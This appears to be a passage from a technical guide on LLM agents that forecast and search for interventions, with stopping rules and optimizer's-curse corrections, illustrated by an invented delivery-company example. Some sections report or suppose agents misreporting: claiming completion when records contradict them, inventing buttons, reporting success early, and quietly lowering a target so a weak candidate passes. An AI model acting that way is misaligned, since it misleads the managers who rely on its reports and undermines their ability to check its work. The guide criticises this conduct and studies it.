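In Kirubanandan's tests, the recommended repairs had an average estimated effect of 0.695, on a scale where 1 means turning certain failure into certain success. Their average gain over the actions in similar past episodes was −0.011, which is effectively zero. The results also include a gain of 0.700 by another measure, but that calculation uses −0.011 as the value of the past actions. This is the same number as the average gain, so it looks like a mix-up. Only 0.21% of the recommendations had many matching cases to support them.

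The bigger problem is that an LLM wrote the repairs and their outcomes in the past episodes. It had to, because the sensor readings come from a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines that contains no repairs. The estimator can only recover effects that the LLM put there, so this version adds almost no information to the LLM's own opinion. Nobody tried the recommendations on a real engine.

The system also has no reevaluation loop. A second module re-estimates each effect with a different method, but the result doesn't change the recommendation. About 14% of recommended repairs had a negative estimated effect, and the design doesn't block them. The two methods agreed to within 0.05 in 93% of cases, but this is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both methods learn from the same kind of small, LLM-written sample.

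The design itself makes sense for a company with a real log. The delivery company could apply it to its 2,000 orders, as long as it gave no estimate when too few similar orders had received the action.

### Running experiments in a simulator

A simulator avoids confounding because the program sets the action itself, as do(x) requires. Its results can also contradict the LLM. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-4o to an industrial simulator of crystallization, the process in which a dissolved drug forms crystals. The simulator combines physical equations with parameters fitted to data.

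The user supplies a goal and the current process settings. One agent turns these into a list of requirements, and another plans which simulations would help. A third writes the code for each run, and an ordinary program executes it and returns the numbers or an error message. Two more agents read the plots and write the recommendation. Each experiment changes only one setting and compares the result with the baseline run.

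In one task, the user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometers. GPT-4o on its own suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 to 3 °C per hour to give the crystals more time to grow. When the agents ran both rates in the simulator, the faster one produced larger crystals, so they recommended cooling faster than 5.25 °C per hour.

The simulator's results reversed the advice, but the agents compared only those two rates. Their answer indicates which way to change the rate but doesn't establish that any faster rate would reach 50 micrometers. A reevaluation loop would run the simulator again at, say, 7 °C per hour and compare the result with the target.

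Two senior specialists rated the answers to five tasks. The full system averaged 4.1 out of 5 for correctness and 4.2 for helpfulness, while the versions without a simulator scored below 3. The simulator confirmed 76% of the agents' hypotheses. The agents ran only 64% of the simulations that annotators considered necessary, which is a reason for the surrounding program to require a simulation before every recommendation.

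Changing one setting at a time misses interactions between settings. An earlier cut-off and expediting might each reduce lateness when tested alone, but compete for the same vans when the company does both.

The specialists judged the answers against their own experience, and the paper reports no physical crystallization run. Words that signal uncertainty fell from 57 per 1,000 with GPT-4o alone to 14 with the full system, so if the simulator is wrong about cooling, the agents will give wrong answers with more confidence. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a poor simulator would give the LLM noise instead of knowledge.

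### Trying the action in a copy of the system

A digital twin is the closest thing to a copy of a physical plant. The control agent in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* tests its actions in one, using a cycle of validating and reprompting much like that of the process-plant system of Vyas and colleagues. After a fixed number of attempts, a cautious fallback or a human operator takes over.

The first test used state machines, which are maps of a plant's operating modes and the allowed switches between them. The LLM had to find a route from a faulty mode to normal operation. The program checked each route by following it through the map and rejecting any switch that wasn't allowed. The test had no plant beyond the map, so the program's copy of the plant was exact.

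With up to five reprompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, on maps of up to 25 modes. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, succeeded only 30% of the time on the largest maps. Most reprompts led to routes the models had already tried, despite instructions to avoid them. An ordinary search algorithm would solve these maps perfectly, so the result is better evidence for exact checking than for planning with LLMs.

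The second test used real equipment. The agent had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. On the hardware, GPT-3.5 had a root-mean-square error of 1.26 degrees, close to the 1.14 degrees of a PID controller, the standard industrial method. The gap was much larger on the twin, where GPT-3.5's error was 1.01 degrees and the PID controller's was 0.33.

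In this test, however, the twin mostly replaced the hardware, and the LLM was prompted to calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead. It did this badly. In one comparison, the LLM predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees between the 3rd and the 30th second, while the heat equations gave a rise of 0.5 degrees. In the worked examples, LLMs ignored heat loss or treated the 30 seconds as a single step. If the target had been a rise of 2 degrees, the loop would have accepted an action that raised the temperature by only 0.5 degrees.

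The LLM was also slow. Each decision on the hardware took 34 seconds on average, and the heaters kept running meanwhile, so the forecast started from an outdated temperature. The researchers could pause the clock on the twin. Such a delay hardly matters for a delivery company that plans weeks ahead, but it can rule out a slow predictor for a plant.

### Learning a model from records

In *Policy4OOD*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn from records how laws affect drug deaths, because nobody can write down equations for that effect or build a copy of a state to try a law in. The monthly data cover 48 US states from 2019 to 2024 and include opioid overdose deaths, the text of state laws, and economic, demographic and crime figures.

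An LLM converts the laws into short statements, for example that a monitoring program restricts opioid prescriptions. A neural network reduces these to a shared vocabulary of interventions and combines them with data from the state and its neighbors. A Transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, then takes six months of this history and forecasts deaths for the next six. To predict a law's effect, the user changes the law in the history, runs the model again and subtracts one forecast from the other. A search algorithm can try many combinations of laws to find the one with the fewest predicted deaths.

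Policy4OOD's forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 0.311 when tested against actual deaths in 2023 and 2024, about 3% below the best rival's 0.320. For states left out of training, the gap was about 11%, though results varied widely between three runs. Removing all policy information raised the error from 0.311 to 0.337. Replacing the statements with hand-made policy codes raised it to 0.394, which is worse than using no policy information.

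The predicted effects are much harder to trust. In 2021, Tennessee passed a law that tightened the regulation of addiction treatment. The model predicts about 62 more deaths over six months without the law, but it also predicts more deaths if the state had introduced it six months earlier. Ma and colleagues suggest that early enforcement might have pushed people toward other drugs. But the pandemic was changing death rates quickly, and a model that linked the law to whatever else was happening when it passed could produce the same pattern.

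For Tennessee, the search chose the law that the state had passed. This match with the legislators' choice isn't evidence that the law saved lives. For Virginia, the search chose a Pennsylvania budget law and a West Virginia reorganization of the state's drug policy office over the laws Virginia had passed, but no state has tried that recommendation.

Ma and colleagues state that these effects are not causally identified and that nobody can check them against real outcomes. They base the model's credibility on its forecast accuracy, but accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the predicted effects are right. A model that learned the raw late rates in the delivery log would forecast lateness well as long as dispatchers kept choosing which orders to expedite in the same way, but it would still get the effect of expediting backwards.

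### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Even without confounding, a model can have a low average error and still lead to bad decisions. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) demonstrated this in *Not All Errors Matter* with a simulated agent that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the situation, but only six matter for the task, including the positions of the agent and the key. The others include a color and the positions of moving distractors.

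The researchers took a perfect model of this world and added noise to its predictions. The same planner then used each noisy model to choose its actions:

| Where the noise went | Total prediction error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.020 | 97% |
| Irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant variables | 0.152 | 37% |

The last two models have almost the same total error, but one completes its task far more often. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25. For decision-relevant prediction error, it was −0.84. That measure averages the following quantity over the steps of a forecast:

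```
sum over variables j of  w_j × (predicted_j - actual_j)²
```

The weight w_j is zero for any variable that doesn't affect the decision. Total error uses the same formula with equal weights for all twelve variables.

In a test with 24 models, a simple list of which variables matter worked as well as carefully graded weights. But estimating the weights from a learned model, as someone without the right answers would have to, didn't work. For now, a person who understands the task has to provide the list. The list also changes with the task. For example, the color became decisive once it indicated which of two goals was safe.

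Part of the result follows from the design, because the planner looked only at the six relevant variables. An LLM that reads a long written forecast can be misled by irrelevant details. The measure can also miss rare events. Some learned models had similar average errors but were consistently wrong about an uncommon event that decided the outcome. For a delivery company, that event might be the one week of heavy snow.

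The planner also rounded positions to the nearest square, so noise of less than half a square did no harm. Similarly, a prediction error in a reevaluation loop doesn't change whether a candidate passes unless it moves the forecast across the target. Suppose the true impacts of four candidates are 1, 2, 6 and 7.5 points, and the target is 5. Predictor A forecasts 3, 4, 8 and 9.5, which is 2 points too high every time, but all four forecasts are on the correct side of the target. Predictor B forecasts 1, 2, 4.5 and 7.5. Its average error is less than 0.4 points, but the loop would reject the third candidate, which would have worked. A is better for deciding which candidates pass, though the company shouldn't use its forecasts in a budget.

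Errors in the two forecasts can also cancel. A predictor that overstates lateness by 4 points both with and without the intervention still gets the impact exactly right. But if it is 1 point too high without the intervention and 1 point too low with it, the predicted impact is 2 points too large, even though both forecasts are close. The company therefore has to measure the error in the predicted impact itself, which requires finding cases where it knows the actual impact.

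### Testing a predictor on past interventions

The best source of such cases is the company's own history. Before using a predictor, it can test it on past interventions whose results it already knows:

1. Collect the past interventions. Randomized trials are best, followed by changes that reached some depots before others, and then by simple before-and-after comparisons. Include the failures, which are easy to lose because people rarely write them up. If the predictor is an LLM, leave out results that it could have seen in training or could look up.
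2. Reconstruct what the company knew on the day of each decision, and remove everything later. Use the same outcome, population and time horizon as for the new target.
3. Have the predictor forecast the outcome with and without each intervention, and subtract the two in code. Save the forecasts before anyone compares them with the results. Run an LLM several times to see how much its answers vary, but don't treat agreement between the runs as evidence that they're right.
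4. Count how often the predictor put an intervention on the correct side of the target. Then look at the size and direction of its errors, separately for each kind of intervention. A predictor that is good at staffing changes may be useless for price changes.
5. Compare it with simple rules, such as "nothing meets the target" or "every intervention achieves the past average". An expensive predictor that can't beat these isn't worth running.
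6. Edit some of the cases. The forecast should move when an important detail changes and stay put when an irrelevant one does, such as the name of the depot. Check that each edited case still makes sense.

Suppose the company finds 12 past interventions, and the (invented) results are:

| | Met the target | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor accepted it | 4 | 1 |
| Predictor rejected it | 1 | 6 |

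The predictor was right 10 times out of 12. The rule "nothing meets the target" would have been right 7 times and caught every failure, but it would never have recommended anything.

The right-hand column also gives an estimate of 6 out of 7, or 86%, for *q*, the chance that the check catches a proposal that would fall short. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 42% to nearly 100%, but it is still useful. For the earlier cut-off, where 40% of proposals fall short and a failure costs $50,000, this range implies that the check saves about $8,400 to $20,000 per proposal before subtracting the cost of wrongly rejected ideas, and even $8,400 would pay for many simulator runs.

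## Searching for alternatives and stopping

When an intervention's predicted impact falls short of the target, the agent needs another candidate. The staff reminders have a predicted impact of 2 points against a target of 5, so the agent can strengthen them, change one part, combine them with another intervention, or propose a new one.

### What to change after a rejection

| Move | Delivery example | When it makes sense |
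|---|---|---|
| Strengthen | Send reminders twice a day | The shortfall is small and a larger dose should do more |
| Change one part | Remind the packers instead of the drivers | One detail explains the shortfall |
| Combine | Send reminders and move the cut-off | The two act on different causes of lateness |
| Start afresh | Drop the reminders and move the cut-off | The first idea doesn't touch the main cause |

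Strengthening the reminders looks hopeless here, because they would have to work two and a half times as well. A combination is a new candidate and needs its own forecast, since reminders (2 points) and an earlier cut-off (6 points) may add up to less than 8 if they rescue some of the same orders. The loop should also compare the combination with the cut-off alone, because the combination could pass even if the reminders contribute nothing.

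A candidate can fail because the idea is wrong or because that version of the idea is wrong. If a 5 p.m. cut-off fails, a 2 p.m. cut-off might still pass. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that call software tools. In one of its cases, an agent working in the project tracker Linear left out the operation that updates an issue, so adjusting the details of its other operations couldn't have helped.

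Many agents only refine their failed attempts. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that six of the nine LLM-driven ones revise a patch when it fails. An agent can instead generate independent attempts, which avoids repeating the first mistake but doesn't use information from the failure.

Sometimes no small revision is enough. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) tested single-step changes to 100 failed runs in a simulated grid world, and only 62% of the runs had a change with an estimated net gain above 0.10. A loop therefore needs a rule for abandoning an idea, such as asking for a different kind of intervention after two revisions fall short.

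### What to tell the proposer

The list of rejected candidates and their forecasts already helps the proposer, but it can choose among these moves more easily if it also knows the cause of the shortfall. After rejecting the reminders, the delivery loop could send it this (invented) record:

```
Candidate:  remind staff each morning about the 4-day promise
Forecast:   23% late with reminders, 25% without
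Shortfall:  impact of 2 points, 3 below the target
Cause:      most late orders miss the last van of the day
Rejected:   canteen poster (1 point), reminders (2 points)
Limits:     at most $3 extra per order, no rise in damaged parcels
```

The cause of the failure suggests changing the cut-off or the van schedule. A proposer told only that the reminders failed could easily recommend two reminders a day.

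Devil's Advocate, the web agent built by Wang and colleagues, made this kind of mistake when drafting a refund request. The contact form had one box for the message, but the agent planned to type the order number, reason and amount into separate fields. Its revised plan added the purchase date and a fuller explanation, but still used three fields that didn't exist. An error message naming the missing fields would have ruled out both plans.

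Near-copies can also use up most of a search. *Organon* (2026) describes a run in which eight nearly identical candidates took up six of eight attempts, while the one attempt outside the group produced the run's largest gain. The system then reserved part of its search for untried topics and began giving the proposer the average score and weakest cases of its starting candidate. Because of a formatting error, the exploring half ran without any topics until the system found the error in its log.

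A score alone doesn't prevent this narrowing. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) followed agents working on machine-learning competitions. New strategies made up about 75% of their classified behavior early in a run and 25% by the end, while parameter adjustments rose from about 15% to over 50%. Some narrowing is sensible once an approach works, but the agents narrowed their search faster than human competitors.

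*PACEvolve* (2026) found that failed attempts fill the model's context and discourage varied proposals. A short entry such as "reminders at any frequency: at most 2.5 points" keeps the lesson without the full transcript. *OR-Agent* (2026) similarly returns to the best version so far and keeps a diagnosis of the failed variants.

The proposer must also be able to use the feedback. In *EvoFlux* (2026), random edits to tool workflows scored about as well as edits guided by error reports for three of four small models (1.17 and 1.25 with Llama-3.2-3B, for example). Only Qwen3.5-4B gained clearly from the reports, so a company using a very small model as its proposer should test whether the feedback helps.

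### Preparing alternatives before acting

Devil's Advocate prompts GPT-4 for alternatives before each action and goes back to them if the first choice turns out badly. It rewrites the whole plan only when no alternatives are left.

On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the agent succeeded in 23.5% of tasks after seven rounds. A tree-search agent called LATS reached 22.7%, and an agent that only planned, acted and revised its plan reached 19.8%. The 3.5% improvement reported in the abstract appears to be relative to LATS. The absolute difference is 0.8 percentage points, or six or seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

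The reduction in plan revisions is larger, with 0.64 revisions per task compared with 1.16 for LATS. Asking for an action that differs from the first may also produce more variety than sampling repeatedly. Wang and colleagues suggest that overly similar samples explain why LATS's success rate fell in the fifth round.

The drawback is that the agent writes its alternatives before it knows why the first action failed. A delivery agent that prepared three backups for the reminders might list a poster, a text message and a staff meeting, none of which changes when the last van leaves.

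### Running small edits

Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, wait for a failure and then run the alternatives. Their method needs a task that a program can check and reset, such as a database query, a proof or a code repair:

1. After an action fails, an LLM proposes up to four edits, each changing one part. If a query for people aged at least 18 uses `age > 18`, one edit is `age >= 18`.
2. The program runs each edit from a copy of the original state and scores the result from 0 to 1.
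3. It subtracts the failed action's score. An edit that gains more than 0.05 can enter a memory, along with the conditions under which it applies.
4. On later tasks, a small trained network decides whether to show the LLM one of these corrections.

The subtraction resembles predicted impact, but it uses the failed action as its baseline instead of no action, and the program measures both terms by running the actions.

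With gpt-oss-120b, the full method raised a basic agent's average score across four domains from 39.0 to 57.5. It added 8.2 points to an agent that already used Reflexion. Storing the corrections without running them first reduced these gains to 5.2 and 2.1 points.

However, most of the benefit comes from reusing corrections on later tasks. The version closest to a reevaluation loop, which tested alternatives for the current task and saved nothing, gained 7.1 and 3.4 points.

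Generating more candidates helped little without a reliable way to check them. Pu and colleagues also generated five candidates per task and had an LLM pick one. This lowered the average score in three of the four combinations of model and agent, and used roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as many tokens.

A delivery company won't get checks as good as these. The database checker, for instance, compares each query's result with a known right answer. But the stored conditions are worth copying. Removing them raised harmful uses of a correction from 11.8% to 34.2% on tasks that looked like an earlier one but needed a different answer. The delivery loop's list could record that a candidate fell short "with the current four vans", so the proposer can reconsider it when the company buys a fifth.

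### Repairing one step of a plan

When one step of a plan changes, the later steps need checking too, because the change can alter all of them. For example, in a delivery plan, moving the order cut-off changes how many parcels are ready for each van, so the old loading plan no longer applies. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by rerunning the later steps.

One program takes a failed run and asks an LLM for three small corrections to each step. It inserts a correction, reruns the steps that follow and checks the final answer. If the answer is now correct, the program counts the step as a cause of the failure. It keeps the smallest correction that works.

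This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, but some checks were more reliable than others. For Python exercises, the program ran the repaired code against tests. For school math and two kinds of web research, an LLM predicted or graded the outcome. The researchers audited 30 repairs from each web benchmark by hand. Of those they could judge, 86% were right on the medical benchmark and 91% on the other. Correcting for the wrong repairs lowers the medical benchmark's repair rate from 44.5% to 38.4%.

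The repair prompt also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 63% to 41% on the harder general web benchmark but rose from 54% to 61% on the Python exercises. Nobody choosing an intervention has the correct answer in advance, so the Python result better indicates how a loop would perform.

On those exercises, however, Self-Refine repaired 80% of failures and CausalFlow repaired 41%. The 41% is uncertain because the reported 523 passes and 488 failures total 1,011, more than the 947 programs listed.

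Preferring the smallest successful change makes sense for a company because small changes are easier to explain and reverse. In Bonagiri and colleagues' tests, dropping the preference made the edits larger and hardly affected the repair rate. But their program measures size by comparing the text of the two versions piece by piece, so moving a cut-off from 4 p.m. to 3 p.m. would count as about the same size as moving it to 9 a.m. For interventions, cost or the number of customers affected would be a better measure.

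### Improving the best plan so far

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CityPlanner*, search by repeatedly improving one plan. Their agent allocates land, adds roads or places charging stations on maps of Chinese cities:

1. The agent reads the map data and builds a first plan, with up to three tries.
2. A program checks the plan against the rules, such as the budget, and calculates a score.
3. The agent receives the best plan so far and the program's diagnosis, and proposes a revision.
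4. The program accepts the revision only if it is better. A valid plan always beats an invalid one, and between valid plans the higher score wins.
5. The search ends after three rounds without an improvement.

Each round starts with a fresh context, so old transcripts don't accumulate.

When the LLM DeepSeek could only write text, 17% to 28% of its plans were valid, depending on the task. When it had access to the program's files, commands and evaluator, 96% to 100% were valid. The two setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the evaluator's feedback.

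Repeated improvement contributed much less. After training, a small Qwen model already produced valid plans every time, and the search raised its scores by 4.9% on average. A company might therefore gain more from using a better proposer and checking plans exactly against its own limits than from running many extra rounds of search.

CityPlanner had the best score in eight of nine comparisons, though often by a small margin. On small road networks, a conventional search method beat it by 0.717 to 0.609. The evaluator only applies a formula to a map. For charging stations, the formula combines coverage, distance and waiting time, then subtracts cost, so a high score doesn't show that drivers would use the stations.

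### Whether replanning helps web agents

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) measures what happens when an agent replaces a plan that has failed on a real website. It uses 104 tasks, such as finding a shop's opening hours, and most of its tests use GPT-5-nano.

The agent writes a list of subgoals and tries to complete them one by one. If a subgoal keeps failing, the agent gets its old plan, its history of actions and a description of the failure, and decides whether the plan can be saved. If so, it continues from the last successful subgoal. Otherwise, it starts over. The study allowed one such round.

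After replanning, the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks, even though its new plans matched the human-written ones less closely. The share of human-written steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. The agent had explored the site by the time it replanned, so its new subgoals probably fitted the actual pages better.

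The fall in matches may also be partly an artifact. An agent that keeps its plan is prompted to list only the remaining steps, so a comparison with the full human plan could count finished steps as missing. Missing steps did rise from 2.2% to 14.5% for the PDDL plans, but hardly changed for the ordinary-language plans.

The gain in success is harder to attribute to the new plan, because replanning also gave the agent more attempts. The gain was minimal for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An LLM judged success, and it agreed with a manual review in 43 of 50 cases.

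Poor execution limits how much a better plan can help an agent. Even with human-written plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of failures it repeated one action more than three times. Aghzal and colleagues tested replanning after real failures, so their results don't establish that replanning after a predicted shortfall would help as much.

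### When to stop

| Rule | The search ends when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First to pass | A candidate reaches the target | The order of proposals decides the winner |
| Best of a fixed number | The loop has checked, say, five candidates | It keeps paying after finding an excellent one |
| Patience limit | Several checks in a row bring no gain | Near-copies use up the patience |
| Cost limit | The money or time runs out | It ignores whether the next check is likely to help |

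Suppose the delivery agent's proposals arrive in this order, with these invented forecasts:

| Check | Candidate | Predicted impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff reminders | 2 |
| 2 | Earlier cut-off | 6 |
| 3 | Canteen poster | 1 |
| 4 | Expedite every order | 7.5 |
| 5 | Two reminders a day | 2.5 |
| 6 | Reminders and poster | 3 |
| 7 | Bonus for fast packing | 4 |

Under the first-to-pass rule, the loop stops at check 2 and recommends the earlier cut-off. With a patience limit of three, it stops at check 7, after checks 5, 6 and 7 bring no improvement, and recommends expediting. The five extra checks add 1.5 points of predicted impact, which justifies a few seconds of simulation per check but not an eight-week depot trial for each. Expediting also costs $2 per order, so the company shouldn't rank the candidates by impact alone.

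The target is by definition the smallest acceptable impact, so stopping at the first intervention predicted to meet it is a reasonable default. A longer search also creates more chances to choose an intervention whose forecast is too high by luck. Whichever stopping rule the company chooses, it also needs a cost limit in case no intervention meets the target.

A company can also calculate whether another check is worthwhile. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies a classic problem called Pandora's box to sampling from an LLM. Each box holds an unknown reward and costs money to open, and the player can stop at any time and keep the best reward found. If all the boxes are alike, the player should open another only while

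```
expected gain over the best reward so far > cost of opening a box
```

Suppose each point of impact is worth $1,000 and a check costs $300. One new proposal in ten has an impact of 7.5 points, two in ten have 6, and the rest miss the target and are worth nothing. Before any proposal passes, the expected gain from a check is 0.1 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.95 points, or $1,950, so the search should continue. Once a proposal with an impact of 6 has passed, the expected gain from another check is 0.1 × (7.5 − 6) = 0.15 points, or $150, so the search should stop. If a check cost $50, the search should continue.

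The company would have to estimate those odds from earlier searches, and they change as the proposer learns from feedback or runs out of ideas. Still, deciding whether to continue based on the likely gain can work better than running a fixed number of rounds. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that three models' outputs improved less with each round of self-refinement, while the cost rose steadily. A single-threshold stopping rule consistently did better than a fixed number of rounds. The experiments measured output quality, so they support the general approach more than any particular threshold for interventions.

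### When no candidate meets the target

An agent that is allowed to stop when no candidate passes doesn't have to recommend an inadequate one, but this helps only if the agent does stop. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks for which they lacked essential capabilities and found that they frequently carried on anyway.

Agents don't always report a problem when they have the option. The agents in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) could report that a task was impossible or message the user. Some still invented buttons, filled in the wrong fields or reported success early.

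The surrounding program should therefore compare the forecast with the target rather than rely on the agent's account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished when the system's records contradict them. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, such claims made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. LLM judges reading the agents' actions could barely detect these failures, with a best score of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing.

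The same separation also keeps the agent from lowering the target. Suppose the company wants a 5-point reduction because its largest customer will leave if more than 20% of orders are late. If the agent runs out of ideas and quietly changes the target to 2 points, the reminders pass the check. The manager sees an approved intervention, but 23% of orders still arrive late and the customer leaves.

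The manager may have a good reason to lower the target, such as the customer agreeing to accept 22%. The manager should do so openly, with the old target, the new one and the reason on record. The loop should then compare every rejected candidate with the new target, because one of them may now pass at a lower cost.

A useful failure report gives the best candidate, its shortfall, the number of checks and the reason the search stopped. It should also list candidates that reached the target but broke a limit. For example, if a private courier would cut lateness by 8 points but cost $4 per order, the manager can decide whether to keep the $3 limit. If no candidate passed in seven checks, the report shouldn't describe the target as impossible, because an eighth check might have found one that did.

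## Accepting a candidate after repeated attempts

An eighth check might find an intervention that passes only because its forecast is wrong. Each new candidate's forecast has its own error, so a loop that searches until some forecast reaches the target selects for favorable errors as well as good interventions.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They should expect that option to deliver less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average.

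Their simplest example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who trusts it is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best option. The chosen option's true value is at most that of the best option. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

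The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot, because the best one then usually wins anyway. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.)

A loop that stops at the first candidate to pass doesn't rank its forecasts, but requiring them to meet a target favors overestimates much as ranking does. Suppose staff reminders actually cut lateness by 2 points, and the predictor's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecast for reminders reaches the 5-point target only if the error is at least +3, which happens about 7% of the time. When it does, the forecast averages 5.9 points, nearly 4 too high.

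### How much an accepted forecast overstates

In practice, the proposer's ideas vary in quality. Suppose (again with invented figures) that their true reductions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2, and that the predictor adds an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The forecasts then have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.83.

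```
one candidate passes:            P(forecast >= 5) = P(Z >= 3/2.83) = 14%
at least one of ten passes:      1 - 0.856^10 = 79%
average forecast when accepted:  6.5 points
average true reduction:          4.2 points
```

The search accepts a candidate within ten attempts 79% of the time, but the accepted interventions average less than the 5-point target, and only about 30% of them actually reach it. Even a perfect predictor would find a 5-point intervention within ten attempts only half the time, so the higher rate is a sign that the search is accepting interventions that fall short.

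The best estimate of a candidate's true effect lies between its own forecast and the average candidate:

```
expected reduction = 2 + 0.5 × (forecast - 2)
```

The 0.5 is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences between candidates, 4 / (4 + 4). A candidate therefore needs a forecast of 8 points to have an expected reduction of 5. If this predictor produced the forecasts in the earlier search, the earlier cut-off (forecast at 6 points) would have an expected reduction of 4 points and expediting (forecast at 7.5) would have one of 4.75, so neither would meet the target.

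As long as the proposer's ideas stay equally good, the number of attempts doesn't affect the 4.2 figure. A candidate that passes on the ninth attempt is as good, on average, as one that passes on the first. More attempts only make the loop more likely to accept something. If a loop instead picks the best of a fixed number of candidates, its overestimate grows with that number, from 1.2 points with three candidates to 2.2 with ten.

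### When the proposer has no good ideas

Now suppose the target is 3 points and all the proposer's ideas, like the canteen poster, have no effect. With the same prediction error, each idea has a 6.7% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 50% after ten attempts and 75% after twenty.

A company usually doesn't know whether it is in this situation, so a late pass is more suspect than an early one. Suppose that for half of its problems the ideas average 2 points, as before, and for the other half every idea is worthless. With a target of 3, 16% of the candidates that pass on the first attempt come from the second half. That share rises to 46% on the fifth attempt and 85% on the tenth.

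Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in math problems, where an LLM produced solutions until an automatic checker accepted one. Human experts re-examined a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% of those accepted after two attempts to be wrong, 35% after three or four attempts, and 49% after five to eight. Two LLM judges showed the same trend but flagged at most about half as many errors.

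The best number of attempts can therefore be small even when computing cost is ignored. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. With computing cost set to zero, and accepting such a program assumed to do four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. The models solved the easy tasks early, and false passes were more likely on the hard tasks that remained.

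### Errors that candidates share

The calculations so far assume that each forecast has its own error. In a reevaluation loop, though, all the candidates share a baseline. If the predictor overstates how many orders would be late without any change, it overstates every candidate's impact by the same amount.

In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the two options share the same error, this falls to 50%, and the average disappointment is zero.

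The same thing happens in the delivery example:

| Up to ten attempts | Independent errors | One error shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Some candidate passes, target 5 | 79% | 51% |
| Average forecast when accepted | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Average true reduction when accepted | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Some worthless candidate passes, target 3 | 50% | 7% |

If half of the error variance is shared, the last figure is about 30%. Shared errors make repeated attempts less dangerous because a new candidate no longer gets a new chance to be lucky. They don't remove the overestimate, since the loop still accepts more often when the shared error is favorable, and in the unlucky 7% of cases every worthless candidate passes.

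### Overstated gains in LLM loops

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where an LLM rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the LLM proposes four rewrites. A program scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the highest-scoring one if it beats the current instructions. Another 600 questions, which the loop never uses, give a better measure of accuracy. This setup tests only the acceptance step, and the error in the scores comes from sampling rather than from a predictor.

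With 16 questions in the small set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new candidates were improvements, depending on the setting.

The gap between reported and real gains was largest, relative to the real gain, when the starting point was already good. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that improves prompts, starting from its best earlier result. With 16 questions, it reported a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

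In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to improve the programs that surround other LLMs. In all five benchmarks, the selected programs scored lower on new tasks than on the tasks used to select them. Some of that drop may have occurred because the researchers removed unstable tasks from two of the selection sets.

### What the remedies cost

All the rules in this table use the delivery example with independent errors and a target of 5:

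| Acceptance rule | The search accepts something | Average true reduction | Accepted candidates that truly reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of at least 5, ten attempts | 79% | 4.2 | 30% |
| Forecast of at least 5, three attempts | 37% | 4.2 | 30% |
| Shrunken forecast of at least 5, ten attempts | 16% | 5.5 | 63% |
| Two independent forecasts of at least 5, ten attempts | 43% | 5.2 | 54% |
| 90% lower bound of at least 5, ten attempts | 22% | 5.3 | 58% |

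**Shrinking the forecast** means using the formula above to pull each forecast toward the average candidate. Smith and Winkler recommend this Bayesian adjustment and call it "disciplined skepticism". It takes no extra predictor runs, but the loop now accepts no candidate 84% of the time.

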